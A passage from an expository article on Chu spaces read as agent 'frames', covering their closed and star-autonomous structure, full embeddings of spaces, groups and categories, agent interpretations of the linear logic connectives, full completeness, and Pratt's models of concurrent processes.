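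We can also check directly that C ⊸ ⊥ is C*. An agent option of C ⊸ ⊥ is a morphism from C to ⊥. Its backward function sends the only column of ⊥ to some environment option e of C. Its forward function g sends each agent option a of C to a world, and the adjointness condition requires g(a) = a · e. Each e therefore gives exactly one morphism, so the rows of C ⊸ ⊥ correspond to the elements of E. The columns of C ⊸ ⊥ are pairs of an agent option a with the only column of ⊥, so they correspond to the elements of A. The entry in row e and column a is a · e, as in the transposed matrix.

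To see that frames form a closed category, take a third frame L = (G, H, ⋄). A morphism from C ⊗ D to L amounts to three functions, p: A × B → G, q: A × H → F and r: B × H → E. They must satisfy

p(a, b) ⋄ x = b ⋆ q(a, x) = a · r(b, x)

for every a in A, b in B and x in H. A morphism from C to D ⊸ L amounts to the same three functions with the same condition. The forward function sends each a to a morphism from D to L, made of p(a, −) and q(a, −), and r is the backward function. This gives the correspondence that the definition of a closed category requires.

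**Set** embeds in the larger category. A set X becomes the frame whose agent options are X and whose environment options are all functions from X to W, so every possible column occurs. A morphism from this frame to D is just a function from X to B, because the frame contains every column the backward function could require. On the strength reading, this is the weakest agent with the options X, since its environment might respond to them in any way.

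### No worlds, one world and two worlds

If W is empty, the evaluation map from A × E to W can exist only if A or E is empty. Frames with no columns behave like sets, since a morphism from (A, ∅) to (B, ∅) is a function from A to B. Frames with no rows behave like sets with the arrows reversed. The frame null belongs to both families. There is exactly one morphism from each frame without rows to each frame without columns. The frame 1 equals ⊤, and ⊥ equals 0.

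If W has one world, every cell has the same entry, so a frame is a pair of sets. The adjointness condition always holds, so a morphism from (A, E) to (B, F) is any pair of functions A → B and F → E. The category is therefore **Set** × **Set**^op. Every frame with at least one row and one column is biextensionally equivalent to the frame with a single cell, and every other frame is equivalent to 0, ⊤ or null.

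Barr thinks the construction should have been discovered through the one-world case. The product of any category with its opposite is obviously self-dual, but it is surprising that it also has a suitable tensor. Over one world, the agent options of (A, E) ⊗ (B, F) are A × B, and each environment option is a pair of functions, one from A to F and one from B to E.

A second step then recovers frames over any W. Let M be the one-world frame with one agent option and with W as its set of environment options. M is a monoid, an object with an associative multiplication and a unit, so it can act on other objects as numbers act on vectors by scaling them. An action of M on (A, E) is a morphism from M ⊗ (A, E) to (A, E) that obeys the usual rules. The agent options of M ⊗ (A, E) are essentially A, and its environment options are pairs of an element of E and a function from A to W. The backward function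 of the action therefore sends each e in E to such a pair. By the rules, the element in the pair must be e itself, so the only choice is the function from A to W, which is column e of a matrix over W.

With two worlds, "in" and "out", frames already include all topological spaces, written as matrices of points and open sets. For example, one space has points p and q and the open sets ∅, {p} and {p, q}:

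| | ∅ | {p} | {p, q} |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | out | in | in |
| q | out | out | in |

The adjointness condition forces the backward function to send each open set to its preimage. This matrix therefore has three morphisms to itself, given by the identity and the two constant functions. Swapping p and q does not give a morphism, because the preimage of {p} would be {q}, which is not open.

Topological spaces have a *full embedding* in the category of frames over two worlds. Each space has its own frame, and the morphisms between two such frames correspond one to one to the continuous functions between the spaces. *Chu construction*, an article in the online encyclopedia nLab, explains that partially ordered sets embed too. For these, the columns are the sets that contain every element above any of their members. Biextensional collapse is a standard operation for spaces, merging points that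 belong to exactly the same open sets.

### How much mathematics frames can represent

Chu spaces over larger alphabets can represent far more kinds of structure. Pratt proved in 1993 that structures defined by relations of total arity n embed fully in the Chu spaces over 2ⁿ letters, where the arity of a relation is the number of elements it relates. A directed graph has one relation of arity 2, "there is an arrow from x to y", so the embedding uses four letters. A group operation gives a relation of arity 3, "x + y = z", so the embedding for groups uses eight. Pratt lectured on these representations at a summer school in Coimbra in 1999. In *The notion of Chu space* (1997), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, he says that Chu spaces can "mimic" such structures.

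For example, a group can be represented by a frame with a row for each element of the group. The eight letters are the subsets of {red, green, blue}, and a column assigns one of these subsets to each element. The frame has a column for every assignment in which, whenever x + y = z, at least one of these conditions holds: x has red, y has green, or z has blue.

If a function g between two groups preserves addition, composing it with an allowed column of the target gives an allowed column of the source, so g is the forward half of a morphism. If instead x + y = z but g(x) + g(y) ≠ g(z), we can build a column of the target by giving every element all three colours, then removing red from g(x), green from g(y) and blue from g(z). This column is allowed because g(x) + g(y) ≠ g(z). Composing it with g gives a column in which x lacks red, y lacks green and z lacks blue. That column is not allowed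 because x + y = z, so g is not part of any morphism. The forward halves of morphisms are therefore exactly the functions that preserve addition.

This representation is wasteful. The post *Chu are you* counts 41 columns for the two-element group, out of 8² = 64 possible assignments, and 1,045 for the Klein four-group.

In 1996 Pratt presented a still more general result. Every small category, meaning one whose arrows form a set, embeds fully in the Chu spaces whose alphabet is that set of arrows. Represent an object X by a matrix with a row for each arrow u into X, a column for each arrow v out of X, and the composite v ∘ u in the cell. An arrow t: X → Y then gives a morphism that sends each row u to t ∘ u and each column v of Y's matrix to v ∘ t. The adjointness condition is

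(v ∘ t) ∘ u = v ∘ (t ∘ u),

which is just associativity. To show that there are no other morphisms, let (g, h) be any morphism between the two matrices, and let t = h(id_Y). Applying the condition to the column id_Y gives g(u) = t ∘ u for every u. In particular g(id_X) = t, so t runs from X to Y. Applying the condition to the row id_X then gives h(v) = v ∘ t for every v.

### What the generality implies for agency

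Such representations require only that the set of worlds be large enough. Petrakis (2021), in *Chu representations of categories related to constructive mathematics*, records the standard result that a one-to-one function from one alphabet to another induces a full embedding of Chu spaces. The four worlds of the umbrella example are therefore enough to represent every topological space and every directed graph. A graph is represented by a frame with the right pattern of "ur", "us", "nr" and "ns", and the morphisms between such frames correspond to the morphisms between the graphs.

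Because frames allow every function from A × E to W, a theorem that holds for all frames also holds for graphs and spaces, and cannot by itself distinguish agents from anything else. Any claims specifically about agency must come from the interpretation of W and from extra conditions on frames.

This generality also rules out a complete catalogue of agents. The smallest frames fit into a short table. But a list of all frames over two worlds, up to biextensional equivalence, would have to include every topological space whose points can be distinguished by open sets, and a list over eight worlds would have to include every group.

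Garrabrant's concepts for interpreting frames leave out most of this structure. Between any two groups there is a function that preserves addition by sending everything to the identity element. The frames of any two groups therefore have morphisms in both directions, so on the strength reading all groups are equally strong agents. They also have the same two ensurable sets, W itself and W without the empty set of colours, and only the identity element ensures the smaller one. The agent of any non-empty topological space can ensure only W, because the column for the empty set contains only "out" and the column for the whole space contains only "in". Chu spaces can represent so much because their morphisms carry detailed information, and considering only whether a morphism exists, or what an agent can guarantee, discards nearly all of it.

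### The universal property

In *Chu I*, Pavlović (1997) proves that Chu(**V**, k) is the *cofree* star-autonomous category on **V** and k when **V** also has pushouts, the mirror image of pullbacks. He uses this universal property to answer the suspicion that the construction is ad hoc, which may arise because it can represent almost anything.

Let **D** be a star-autonomous category with the required limits, and let T be a functor from **D** to **Set**. T need only preserve the structure loosely, through functions such as T(X) × T(Y) → T(X ⊗ Y) and a function T(⊥) → W that satisfy suitable conditions. Each object X of **D** then gives a frame with agent options T(X) and environment options T(X*). The frame's evaluation function combines a pair of options into an element of T(X ⊗ X*), sends it to T(⊥) using the evaluation arrow X ⊗ X* → ⊥, and maps the result into W. This defines a functor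 from **D** to frames. Up to isomorphism, it is the only one that respects the tensor and duality and gives back T when one forgets the environment options.

Suppose someone has a different theory of agents, with a way to form teams and a way to exchange agent and environment. If the theory satisfies the axioms and assigns a set of options to each agent and a world to each outcome in this loose sense, it has a canonical translation into frames. This is a better argument for frames than their ability to represent groups, but it depends on accepting duality, and Garrabrant has doubts about duality when the columns represent uncertainty. Pavlović also reports a complaint about an earlier version of his result, that the category in which the construction is universal was ad hoc. He responds by deriving the universal property from a simpler construction that turns arbitrary functors into equivalences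 of categories.

### Weaker settings

Several authors have asked how much of the structure remains under weaker assumptions. Barr (1996), in an earlier paper also called *The Chu Construction*, drops the symmetry of the tensor. Each pair of objects then has two objects of maps, one for each side of the tensor, and an object's left and right duals may differ.

One can also avoid pullbacks by using a *polycategory*, in which an arrow may have several inputs and several outputs. The three functions p, q and r above define an arrow from C and D together to L, even if no frame C ⊗ D exists. Shulman (2018) gives a general construction of this kind, which also covers a related one that Valeria de Paiva derived from Gödel's work in logic. Under additional assumptions, the tensor exists as an object, which makes the result star-autonomous.

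Robin Cockett and Robert Seely introduced *linearly distributive categories*, which drop the requirement that every object have a dual. A star-autonomous category uses duals to define a second way of combining objects, C ⅋ D = (C* ⊗ D*)*, where ⅋ is pronounced "par". In *Cartesian Linearly Distributive Categories*, Kudzman-Blais and Lemay (2025) explain that a linearly distributive category instead takes both ⊗ and ⅋ as basic and connects them by arrows from C ⊗ (D ⅋ L) to (C ⊗ D) ⅋ L. Every star-autonomous category is an example, including the category of frames. A theory of agency built on this notion could combine agents in both ways without treating every environment as an agent.

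Even without duals, the connecting arrows are a strong constraint. Kudzman-Blais and Lemay prove that if ⊗ is the categorical product, ⅋ is the coproduct, and the connecting arrows are isomorphisms, then products and coproducts coincide, as they do for vector spaces but not for sets.

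## The connectives of linear logic as operations on frames

Pratt calls linear logic, which Girard published in 1987, the natural logic of Chu spaces. He adds that Barr's categories of 1979 already contained the essence of linear logic's multiplicative part, and that much of Girard's contribution was the theory of proofs. Each connective corresponds to an operation on frames, and most of these operations can be interpreted in terms of agents.

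### A logic of limited assumptions

In ordinary logic, one may ignore an assumption or use it repeatedly. Melliès (2006), in *Categorical Semantics of Linear Logic*, explains these freedoms through Gerhard Gentzen's rules for *sequents*. A sequent A₁, …, Aₘ ⊢ B₁, …, Bₙ means that if all the formulas on the left hold, at least one on the right does. *Weakening* adds an unneeded assumption, deriving Γ, A ⊢ B from Γ ⊢ B, where Γ is any list of assumptions. *Contraction* merges two copies of an assumption into one, deriving Γ, A ⊢ B from Γ, A, A ⊢ B. Girard removed both rules for ordinary formulas, so assumptions behave like resources that are consumed when used.

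Without these rules, "and" has two versions. Suppose one coin buys either a coffee or a tea. A seller who takes one coin must be ready to serve either drink, but serves only the one the customer picks. In linear logic, this choice is written coffee & tea. Serving both drinks takes two coins and is written coffee ⊗ tea. A proof of B & C uses the same assumptions to prove B and to prove C, while a proof of B ⊗ C divides the assumptions between the two proofs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* (2006), weakening and contraction make the two versions equivalent in classical logic.

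"Or" splits in the same way, into ⊕ and ⅋. The connectives & and ⊕ are called *additive*, and ⊗ and ⅋ *multiplicative*. The law of excluded middle, "A or not A", then has two readings. A ⅋ A* is provable, because it amounts to "A implies A". A ⊕ A* is not, because a proof would have to settle which of the two holds. (The star stands for negation, which on frames is the dual.)

For frames C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), the operations are as follows, where + is the disjoint union of sets.

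| Frame | Agent options | Environment options | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C ⊕ D | A + B | E × F | 0 |
| C & D | A × B | E + F | ⊤ |
| C ⊗ D | A × B | morphisms from C to D* | 1 |
| C ⅋ D | morphisms from C* to D | E × F | ⊥ |
| C ⊸ D | morphisms from C to D | A × F | |

Combining a frame with an operation's unit gives a frame isomorphic to the original. The operation ⊸ is not symmetric and has only a left unit, 1, with 1 ⊸ C ≅ C. Garrabrant checks that all five operations respect biextensional equivalence.

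### Who picks the game

In C ⊕ D, the agent picks which of the two games to play. An agent option is an agent option of C or D, and an environment option is a pair (e, f), with e from C and f from D, because the environment needs a response to either choice. The resulting world is a · e if the agent plays a from C, and b ⋆ f if it plays b from D. Garrabrant's example is a chess player who is considering her openings but could also put her plate on the board and have lunch. The sum of the chess frame and the lunch frame describes her once she notices both possibilities.

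The blind walker shows how much freedom the pairs give the environment. Let C be the frame of a walker who has committed to carrying the umbrella, with the single row ur, us, and let D be the frame of one who has committed to leaving it at home, with the single row nr, ns. Their sum has four columns, which specify the weather if the walker carries the umbrella and then the weather if not:

| | rain, rain | rain, sun | sun, rain | sun, sun |
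|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry | ur | ur | us | us |
| don't carry | nr | ns | nr | ns |

The blind frame has only the outer two columns. In the inner two, the weather depends on whether the walker takes the umbrella. Under "sun, rain", for instance, it rains only if the walker leaves it at home. Garrabrant therefore defines a *sub-sum*, which keeps only some columns of the sum, but enough to recover both original frames up to equivalence. The blind frame is a sub-sum of C and D.

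In C & D, the environment picks the game. The agent chooses a pair (a, b), which is a plan for both games, and the environment plays either some e from E, with the result a · e, or some f from F, with the result b ⋆ f. If we divide the umbrella example by weather instead, one frame has the single column ur, nr and the other has the single column us, ns. Their product is the sighted frame, which has four rows, one for each pair (a, b), and two columns. Their sum has four rows, one for each world, and a single column. In the sum the walker picks the game, which here means picking the weather, so the frame treats the walker and the weather as one agent.

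Control and observation correspond to these two operations. An agent controls S exactly when there is a morphism from 1_S ⊕ 1_T to its frame C, where T is the complement of S, because such a morphism selects one row inside S and another inside T. Garrabrant also shows that S is observable exactly when C is equivalent to a product C₀ & C₁, where the image of C₀ lies in S and the image of C₁ lies outside it.

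Categorically, ⊕ is the coproduct and & is the product. On the strength reading, the agent of C ⊕ D is thus the weakest that is at least as strong as both agents, and the agent of C & D is the strongest that is no stronger than either. Duality exchanges the two operations, as negation exchanges "or" and "and" in De Morgan's laws:

(C ⊕ D)* ≅ C* & D* and (C & D)* ≅ C* ⊕ D*.

### Teams

In C ⊗ D, the two agents act as one team. The team's options are pairs (a, b), since it decides what both members do. Garrabrant motivates its environment options by starting with one member. From the first agent's point of view, the second is part of the environment. An environment for the team must therefore turn each option b of the second agent into an environment option h(b) for the first. It must also turn each option a of the first agent into an environment option g(a) for the second. Both descriptions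 have to give the same world, so

a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a)

for every a and b. This is the condition for (g, h) to be a morphism from C to D*, and the common value is the world that results when the team plays (a, b).

*Altavista and Chu spaces*, a message to the mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, compares such structures to crossword puzzles. For the tensor C ⊗ D, the puzzle is a grid with a line across for each option of C's agent and a line down for each option of D's agent. A solution puts a world in every square so that every line across is a column of D and every line down is a column of C. If neither frame has duplicate columns, these solutions are exactly the environment options of C ⊗ D.

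Garrabrant's example is a vote. Jack, Kate and Luke each vote for or against a party, and each of the eight possible worlds records who voted in favour. In Jack's frame, C_J, the columns list who else votes in favour, and a dash stands for the world in which nobody does:

| | nobody else | Kate | Luke | Kate and Luke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack for | J | JK | JL | JKL |
| Jack against | – | K | L | KL |

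Kate's frame, C_K, is the same with the names exchanged. To find the environment options of C_J ⊗ C_K, we need a function g from Jack's two options to Kate's four columns and a function h from Kate's two options to Jack's four columns. There are 4² = 16 of each, which gives 256 pairs.

Most of them fail. When Jack votes in favour, the world contains J, so g must send this option to one of the two columns in which Kate sees Jack voting in favour. Suppose g sends it to the column "Jack", in which Luke votes against.

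- If Kate also votes in favour, the world is JK, which appears in Jack's frame only in the column "Kate". So h sends Kate's vote in favour to "Kate".
- If Kate votes against, the world is J, so h sends her vote against to "nobody else".
- If Jack votes against and Kate in favour, Jack's frame now gives the world K, so g sends Jack's vote against to "nobody else".

This fixes both functions. If g instead sends Jack's vote in favour to the column "Jack and Luke", the same steps fix everything with L added to each world. Exactly two of the 256 pairs are morphisms, and they correspond to Luke's two votes:

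| | Luke against | Luke for |
|---|---|---|
| both for | JK | JKL |
| only Jack for | J | JL |
| only Kate for | K | KL |
| both against | – | L |

This is Luke's frame transposed, so C_J ⊗ C_K ≅ C_L*. The team of Jack and Kate is Luke's environment. Neither Jack's frame nor Kate's identifies Luke as a separate person, and his two options follow from the requirement that their frames agree.

The tensor distributes over the sum: (C₀ ⊕ C₁) ⊗ D ≅ (C₀ ⊗ D) ⊕ (C₁ ⊗ D). If one member of a team can choose between two games, the team as a whole can choose which of the two that member plays.

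### ⊸ and ⅋

Garrabrant reads C ⊸ D as "D with a C-shaped hole in it". The agent options of C ⊸ D are the interfaces through which the agent of C could play the game of D. Each environment option pairs an agent option of C, which fills the hole, with an environment option of D. Garrabrant's example is a football team missing one player, whose environment consists of the missing player and whatever the team faces.

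In the vote example, removing Jack from the team D = C_J ⊗ C_K leaves exactly Kate. Because C ⊸ D ≅ (C ⊗ D*)* and D* ≅ C_L, removing Jack gives C_J ⊸ D ≅ (C_J ⊗ C_L)*. By the same calculation as before, C_J ⊗ C_L ≅ C_K*, so C_J ⊸ D ≅ C_K.

However, the definition always refers to a particular D. One reader of Garrabrant's posts wanted to use ⊸ to model roles in organisations, which different people can fill, but could only get a hole in one specific frame.

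The remaining connective, ⅋, is the De Morgan dual of the tensor, so C ⅋ D ≅ (C* ⊗ D*)*. The environments of C and D choose e and f independently, and an agent option must turn these choices into a consistent world. Garrabrant finds ⅋ much harder to interpret than ⊗ and doesn't expect to use it often. The two agents must be large enough for each one's environment to fit inside the other agent. If anything about the world is settled outside both agents, C ⅋ D is equivalent to 0, which has no agent options. For example, combining the blind frame with itself gives a frame equivalent to 0, because the environment in one copy can choose rain while the environment in the other chooses sun.

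The vote nevertheless suggests what ⅋ can mean when it is not trivial. C_J* is the team of Kate and Luke, and C_K* is the team of Jack and Luke. Between them, these teams include everyone. By De Morgan's law,

C_J* ⅋ C_K* ≅ (C_J ⊗ C_K)* ≅ C_L,

so combining the teams gives Luke, the one person who belongs to both. Here ⅋ picks out the overlap of two agents that together cover the world. Few agents that one would want to model come in such pairs, so the example supports Garrabrant's view that the operation has little use for agency.

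The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an easier reading of ⅋, in which formulas are agents in a search for a proof. B ⅋ C splits into B and C, which then work in parallel, while B & C produces two copies of the surroundings, with B in one and C in the other. But this reading of proof search does not carry over to the rows of a frame.

### Teams that the tensor gets wrong

The tensor includes every way in which each agent could fit into the other's environment, whether or not it makes sense in the situation. The vote conceals this because its worlds record every ballot, so only sensible combinations fit. (Extra ones appear once the worlds record only the result.)

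The tensor does not correctly describe a simple joint search, in which two people look for a prize in the same two boxes. If each person has the two-box search frame, their tensor has four rows and two columns. In one column they find the prize exactly when they open the same box, and in the other exactly when they open different boxes. In a real search, if the prize is on the left and one person opens the left-hand box, the prize is found whatever the other person does. The tensor cannot include this case because, once one person's choice is fixed, the other's outcomes must match a column of the lone searcher's frame, and that frame has no column in which both options lead to "found".

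Suppose we add that column to each frame. The crossword then has seven solutions. These are all the 2 × 2 grids whose lines contain at least one "found", both across and down. The two that describe the real situation are:

| | prize on the left | prize on the right |
|---|---|---|
| both open left | found | not found |
| first left, second right | found | found |
| first right, second left | found | found |
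| both open right | not found | found |

The other five include the two strange columns from before, and one in which the prize turns up whatever anyone does.

Garrabrant's remedy is the *sub-tensor*, which keeps a set X of the tensor's columns. For each agent, treating the other agent's options together with X as the environment must give back the agent's original frame, up to equivalence. The table above passes this test. For the first searcher, the second searcher's option and the position of the prize together produce the columns "found, not found", "not found, found" and "found, found", the same three we started with. The two frames allow the right team but do not determine it, so whoever builds the model has to know which columns to keep.

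### What a proof becomes

If we substitute any frames over W for the variables of a formula and apply the operations, we get a frame. A proof of the formula becomes a morphism from 1 to that frame, which amounts to choosing one of its agent options, or rows.

For example, the proof of P ⊸ P gives the identity morphism for any frame P. Modus ponens, (P ⊗ (P ⊸ Q)) ⊸ Q, gives a morphism that takes an agent option a of P and an interface (g, h) from P to Q and returns g(a). Gentzen's cut rule, which lets a proof use a lemma, corresponds to composing morphisms.

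A formula is unprovable if some assignment of frames to its variables gives a frame with no agent options. For example, P ⊕ P* is unprovable because if P is null, the frame with no agent or environment options, then P ⊕ P* is also null. P ⅋ P* still has an agent option when P is null, because it has the same agent options as P* ⊸ P*, which always include the identity morphism.

### Discarding and copying

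Weakening would require a morphism from every frame C to 1. A team could then drop a member, because there would be a morphism from Γ ⊗ C to Γ ⊗ 1, which is Γ. A morphism from C to 1 has to send each world w to a column of C with w in every row. The two-box search frame has no such column for "found" or for "not found", so it has no morphism to 1, and the team cannot drop the searcher. A team can drop an agent with at least one option only if that agent's environment can bring about any world regardless of what the agent does.

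Copying fails differently. If an agent controls a set S, it has one row inside S and another outside it. In C ⊗ C, the team can play both rows at once, but no world is both inside and outside S. For example, one copy of the blind walker could carry the umbrella while the other leaves it at home. The team therefore has no environment options, and C ⊗ C is equivalent to ⊤. Garrabrant concludes that the tensor makes sense only for agents that do not overlap. In ordinary logic, "A and A" is equivalent to A, but ⊤ has morphisms only to frames without columns, so there is no morphism from C ⊗ C to C unless C has no columns.

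There is nearly always a morphism from C to C ⊗ C, though. For any fixed option b₀ of C's agent, one such morphism sends each a to (a, b₀) and, in the backward direction, each environment option (g, h) of C ⊗ C to h(b₀). The adjointness condition holds because both sides equal a · h(b₀). This hardly copies a, since the second member of the team plays b₀ whatever the first does, and a different b₀ gives a different morphism. The only frame C with no morphism to C ⊗ C is null, because null ⊗ null is 0. That exception is enough to make contraction unprovable, but the deeper reason is that no method of copying works in the same way for all frames. With the additive connective, the agent of C can always play C & C by preparing the same option for both games, since the environment will pick only one of them.

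Linear logic restores copying and discarding for formulas marked with an *exponential*, !C, read "of course C". For frames, one can define !C as the frame that represents the set A, with all functions from A to W as its columns. !C can be discarded because the constant functions supply the columns that a morphism to 1 needs. It can be copied by sending a to (a, a), because !C ⊗ !C has every function from A × A to W as a column. There is also a morphism from !C to C, which keeps a and sends each environment option of C to its column. The law !(C & D) ≅ !C ⊗ !D holds because both sides have agent options A × B and all possible columns.

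The frame !C is copyable, but each of its rows contains every world, so the agent can no longer ensure anything except W. The construction also treats duplicate rows of C as different, because some functions from A to W take different values on them. One therefore has to merge duplicate rows first for equivalent frames to have equivalent exponentials.

### Lafont and Streicher's games

Lafont and Streicher (1991), in *Games semantics for linear logic*, had already treated the triples as games. They called the rows strategies or vectors, the columns co-strategies or forms, and the evaluation map a bracket. They wanted to relate dualities in different parts of mathematics to the meaning of proofs, and they showed that the triples can interpret all of propositional linear logic, including the exponentials.

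According to de Paiva and Pratt, Lafont and Streicher's paper was the first to relate linear logic to games. Garrabrant reads the connectives much as Lafont and Streicher do, with possible worlds in place of abstract outcomes. Later game models were more detailed. *Games in the Semantics of Programming Languages* classes Lafont and Streicher's games as not intensional. Roughly, their games specify what a strategy achieves against each co-strategy but not how the play unfolds, and the same is true of frames.

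### Full completeness

Every proof supplies an option under every interpretation. *Full completeness* is the converse property, that every option available in this uniform way comes from a proof. Ordinary completeness requires only that every valid formula have some proof. Samson Abramsky and Radha Jagadeesan proved full completeness for a different kind of game in *Games and full completeness for multiplicative linear logic* (1994). In their games, every winning strategy of a suitable kind corresponds to a unique proof, but their logic has an extra rule called MIX, which derives A ⅋ B from A ⊗ B.

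MIX fails for frames when W has at least two worlds. If A is ⊥ and B is 1, the rule requires a morphism from ⊥ to 1. Such a morphism would need ⊥ to have columns that each contain a single world, but the only column of ⊥ contains every world.

Devarajan, Hughes and colleagues (1999), in *Full completeness of the multiplicative linear logic of Chu spaces*, proved full completeness without MIX. Their theorem concerns frames over exactly two worlds and formulas built from variables with ⊗, ⅋ and negation, which also gives ⊸. It excludes the units, the additives and the exponentials. For these formulas, the proofs without lemmas correspond one to one to the families of options that satisfy a condition called *binary logicality*. (Proofs that differ only in the order of independent steps count as the same.)

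The condition uses relations between frames. A relation between C and D links some rows of C to rows of D and some columns of C to columns of D. If a row and a column of C are linked to a row and a column of D, both pairs must give the same world. A morphism is the special case in which the row links and the column links form functions in opposite directions. A family of options is logical if it always turns linked inputs into linked outputs.

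For example, a logical family cannot choose the double swap on the two-box search frame P. This frame has two morphisms to itself, the identity and the double swap, so P ⊸ P has two rows. On the one-cell frame that contains "found", the identity is the only choice. We can link that frame's row to "open left" and its column to "prize on the left", because both cells contain "found". A logical family must preserve this link, but the double swap sends "open left" to "open right", which has no link. The family must therefore choose the identity on P.

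An earlier and weaker condition, dinaturality, does not always suffice. Pratt showed that it does when each variable occurs exactly once with each sign, but he also found a dinatural family for (P ⊸ P) ⊸ (P ⊸ P) that corresponds to no proof.

The proof of the theorem starts with Girard's original model of linear logic, in which a formula is a graph. Lafont and Streicher turn a graph into a frame with a row for each set of vertices that are all joined to one another, and a column for each set with no two joined. Each entry is the number of vertices the two sets share, which is always 0 or 1. A graph with a single vertex gives the handshake frame. For Girard's graphs, Tan proved in 1997 that every dinatural family comes from a unique proof in the logic with MIX. Devarajan and colleagues imitate an arbitrary two-world frame by a graph whose vertices are the frame's rows, its columns and the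 cells that contain 1. Logicality extends the result from the graph to the frame.

Finally, Devarajan and colleagues show that the proof never needs MIX by replacing every variable with the handshake frame. In the basic case, the output is "offer" exactly when all the inputs are "offer". Changing any one of those inputs then changes the output, so the proof must use every input. A proof that depended on MIX would contain parts that do not affect each other. They first prove this for formulas of a simple shape, then extend it to the rest by induction.

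The formula (P ⊗ P) ⊸ (P ⊗ P) has two proofs, so by the theorem a team of two identical agents has only two uniform ways to play the game of another such team. Either each member keeps its role or the two swap. A particular frame may allow many more interfaces that depend on the worlds in its cells, such as the driver's morphism that always puts her on the highway. The proofs don't cover these interfaces because they describe only what an agent can do in every situation, and most questions about agency concern a specific one.

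Garrabrant and colleagues call the connection between frames and linear logic deep, but leave it to future work to determine whether it helps with the study of agents. The 1999 full completeness theorem does not cover ⊕ and &, the two connectives with the clearest meaning for agents. De Paiva and Pratt report that attempts in 2000 to extend full completeness to them stalled because nobody had a satisfactory way to represent proofs containing these connectives without irrelevant detail. Hughes and Rob van Glabbeek supplied one in 2003.

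## Chu spaces as models of concurrent processes

In a concurrent process, several things can happen at once, as when a program runs on many machines. Pratt and his student Vineet Gupta modelled such processes as Chu spaces over a small alphabet, at first just 0 and 1. Each row is an *event* and each column is a *state* of the process. The entry is 1 if the event has happened in that state and 0 if not. Their joint 1993 paper, which Pratt summarises in *Recent papers relevant to linear logic*, treats a process as a proposition of Boolean logic that is true in exactly the permitted states.

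### Two events

Take two events, a and b, and write 10 for the state in which a has happened and b has not. If the events are independent, all four states are possible:

| | 00 | 10 | 01 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If a has to come before b, the state 01 cannot occur:

| | 00 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a and b are in conflict, so that at most one of them can happen, 11 cannot occur:

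| | 00 | 10 | 01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One can work out the order of the events from the set of columns, though not from any single cell. By Pratt's (2005) rule in *Rational Mechanics and Natural Mathematics*, a necessarily precedes b if a has happened in every state in which b has. This holds in the second matrix, where b has happened only in 11. In the first matrix, the column 01 shows that a need not precede b, and 10 shows that b need not precede a. Two events conflict if no column has a 1 in both of their rows.

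Earlier models called event structures specify a process by an order on its events and a conflict relation. *Transition and Cancellation in Concurrency and Branching Time* (Pratt 2003) shows that the basic kind allows only four processes on two events a and b: independence, a first, b first, and conflict. Gupta and Pratt accept any set of columns, so two events allow 2⁴ = 16 processes. With three events, sets of columns can express conditions that an order and a conflict relation cannot. For example, a vending machine may require either a dollar bill or four quarters before it releases a drink. Its matrix omits every column in which the drink has come out but neither payment has gone in.

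### Schedules and automata

Read by its rows, the matrix is a schedule that constrains when events happen. Its dual has the states as rows. For "a before b", the dual is:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 |

This is an automaton, a machine that moves from state to state. Pratt permits a transition from x to y if every event that has happened in x has also happened in y, so that no event is ever undone. The automaton above runs from 00 to 10 to 11. Two independent events give a square, with one route from 00 to 11 through 10 and another through 01. Two events in conflict give a fork that ends in either 10 or 01. (The rule also allows a direct jump from 00 to 11, in which both events happen together.)

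Precedence and transition are defined by the same comparison, on rows and columns respectively, but in opposite directions. A later state has more 1s than an earlier one, while a later event has fewer, because it has happened in fewer of the states.

*The Duality of Time and Information in Concurrency and Branching Time* (Pratt 2018) sets out the simplest case, in which a schedule is a partial order on the events. A set of columns has this form if combining columns entry by entry with "or" or with "and" always gives another permitted column. Conflict fails this test because combining 10 and 01 with "or" gives 11, which conflict rules out. The vending machine also fails, because combining "bill and drink" with "quarters and drink" by "and" leaves a drink that nobody has paid for.

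### An event in progress

With only 0 and 1, two independent events have the same matrix as two events that can happen in either order but never at the same time, because all four states occur in both cases. Pratt proves that a different choice of columns would not help. Suppose we want to distinguish three behaviours: a and b happen independently, one at a time in either order, or exactly together. Each behaviour must include 00 and 11, since both events start undone and both get done. Each is also symmetric in a and b, so it includes both 10 and 01 or neither. Only two sets of columns satisfy these conditions, which is too few for three behaviours.

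The proof assumes that each event has a single row with two values. Using separate copies of a and b for each order would avoid this assumption, but the automaton would then have five states and would permanently record which order occurred. It would also need labels to show that the two copies of a are the same event. Another option is to split each event into a start and an end. An event cannot end before it starts, so only three of the four combinations are possible, which in effect gives each event a third value.

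Pratt therefore adds a letter for an event in progress, written T for "transition" in his 2018 slides. Two independent events now have 3² = 9 states, and two events that exclude each other have eight, because TT is missing. The independent process can be drawn as a solid square. The four states without a T are its corners, the four with one T are its sides, and TT is its interior. Mutual exclusion removes the interior. Three children taking turns on two ponies have 27 − 1 = 26 states, because the three cannot all be riding at once, and these states form the surface of a cube.

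The third letter can also express a one-sided conflict, in which b cannot take place once a has finished, but a can still follow b. With two letters, the only way to rule out "a, then b" without imposing an order is to omit 11, which also rules out "b, then a". With three, omitting the state 1T rules out "a, then b" but leaves 11 reachable through 01 and T1.

The intermediate value T also makes it possible to measure how long a process takes. In one step, each event may move from 0 to T or from T to 1, but not from 0 to 1. A sequence of n events needs at least n + 1 steps, since each event can start in the same step that the previous one ends. If the events are independent, two steps are enough.

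Pratt concedes that current software and hardware verification needs only the traditional view, in which nobody observes an action in progress. He wants the finer model for systems whose parts look indivisible but are not. For instance, the user of a component with confidential source code may treat an operation as a single event, although its implementer built it from many smaller ones.

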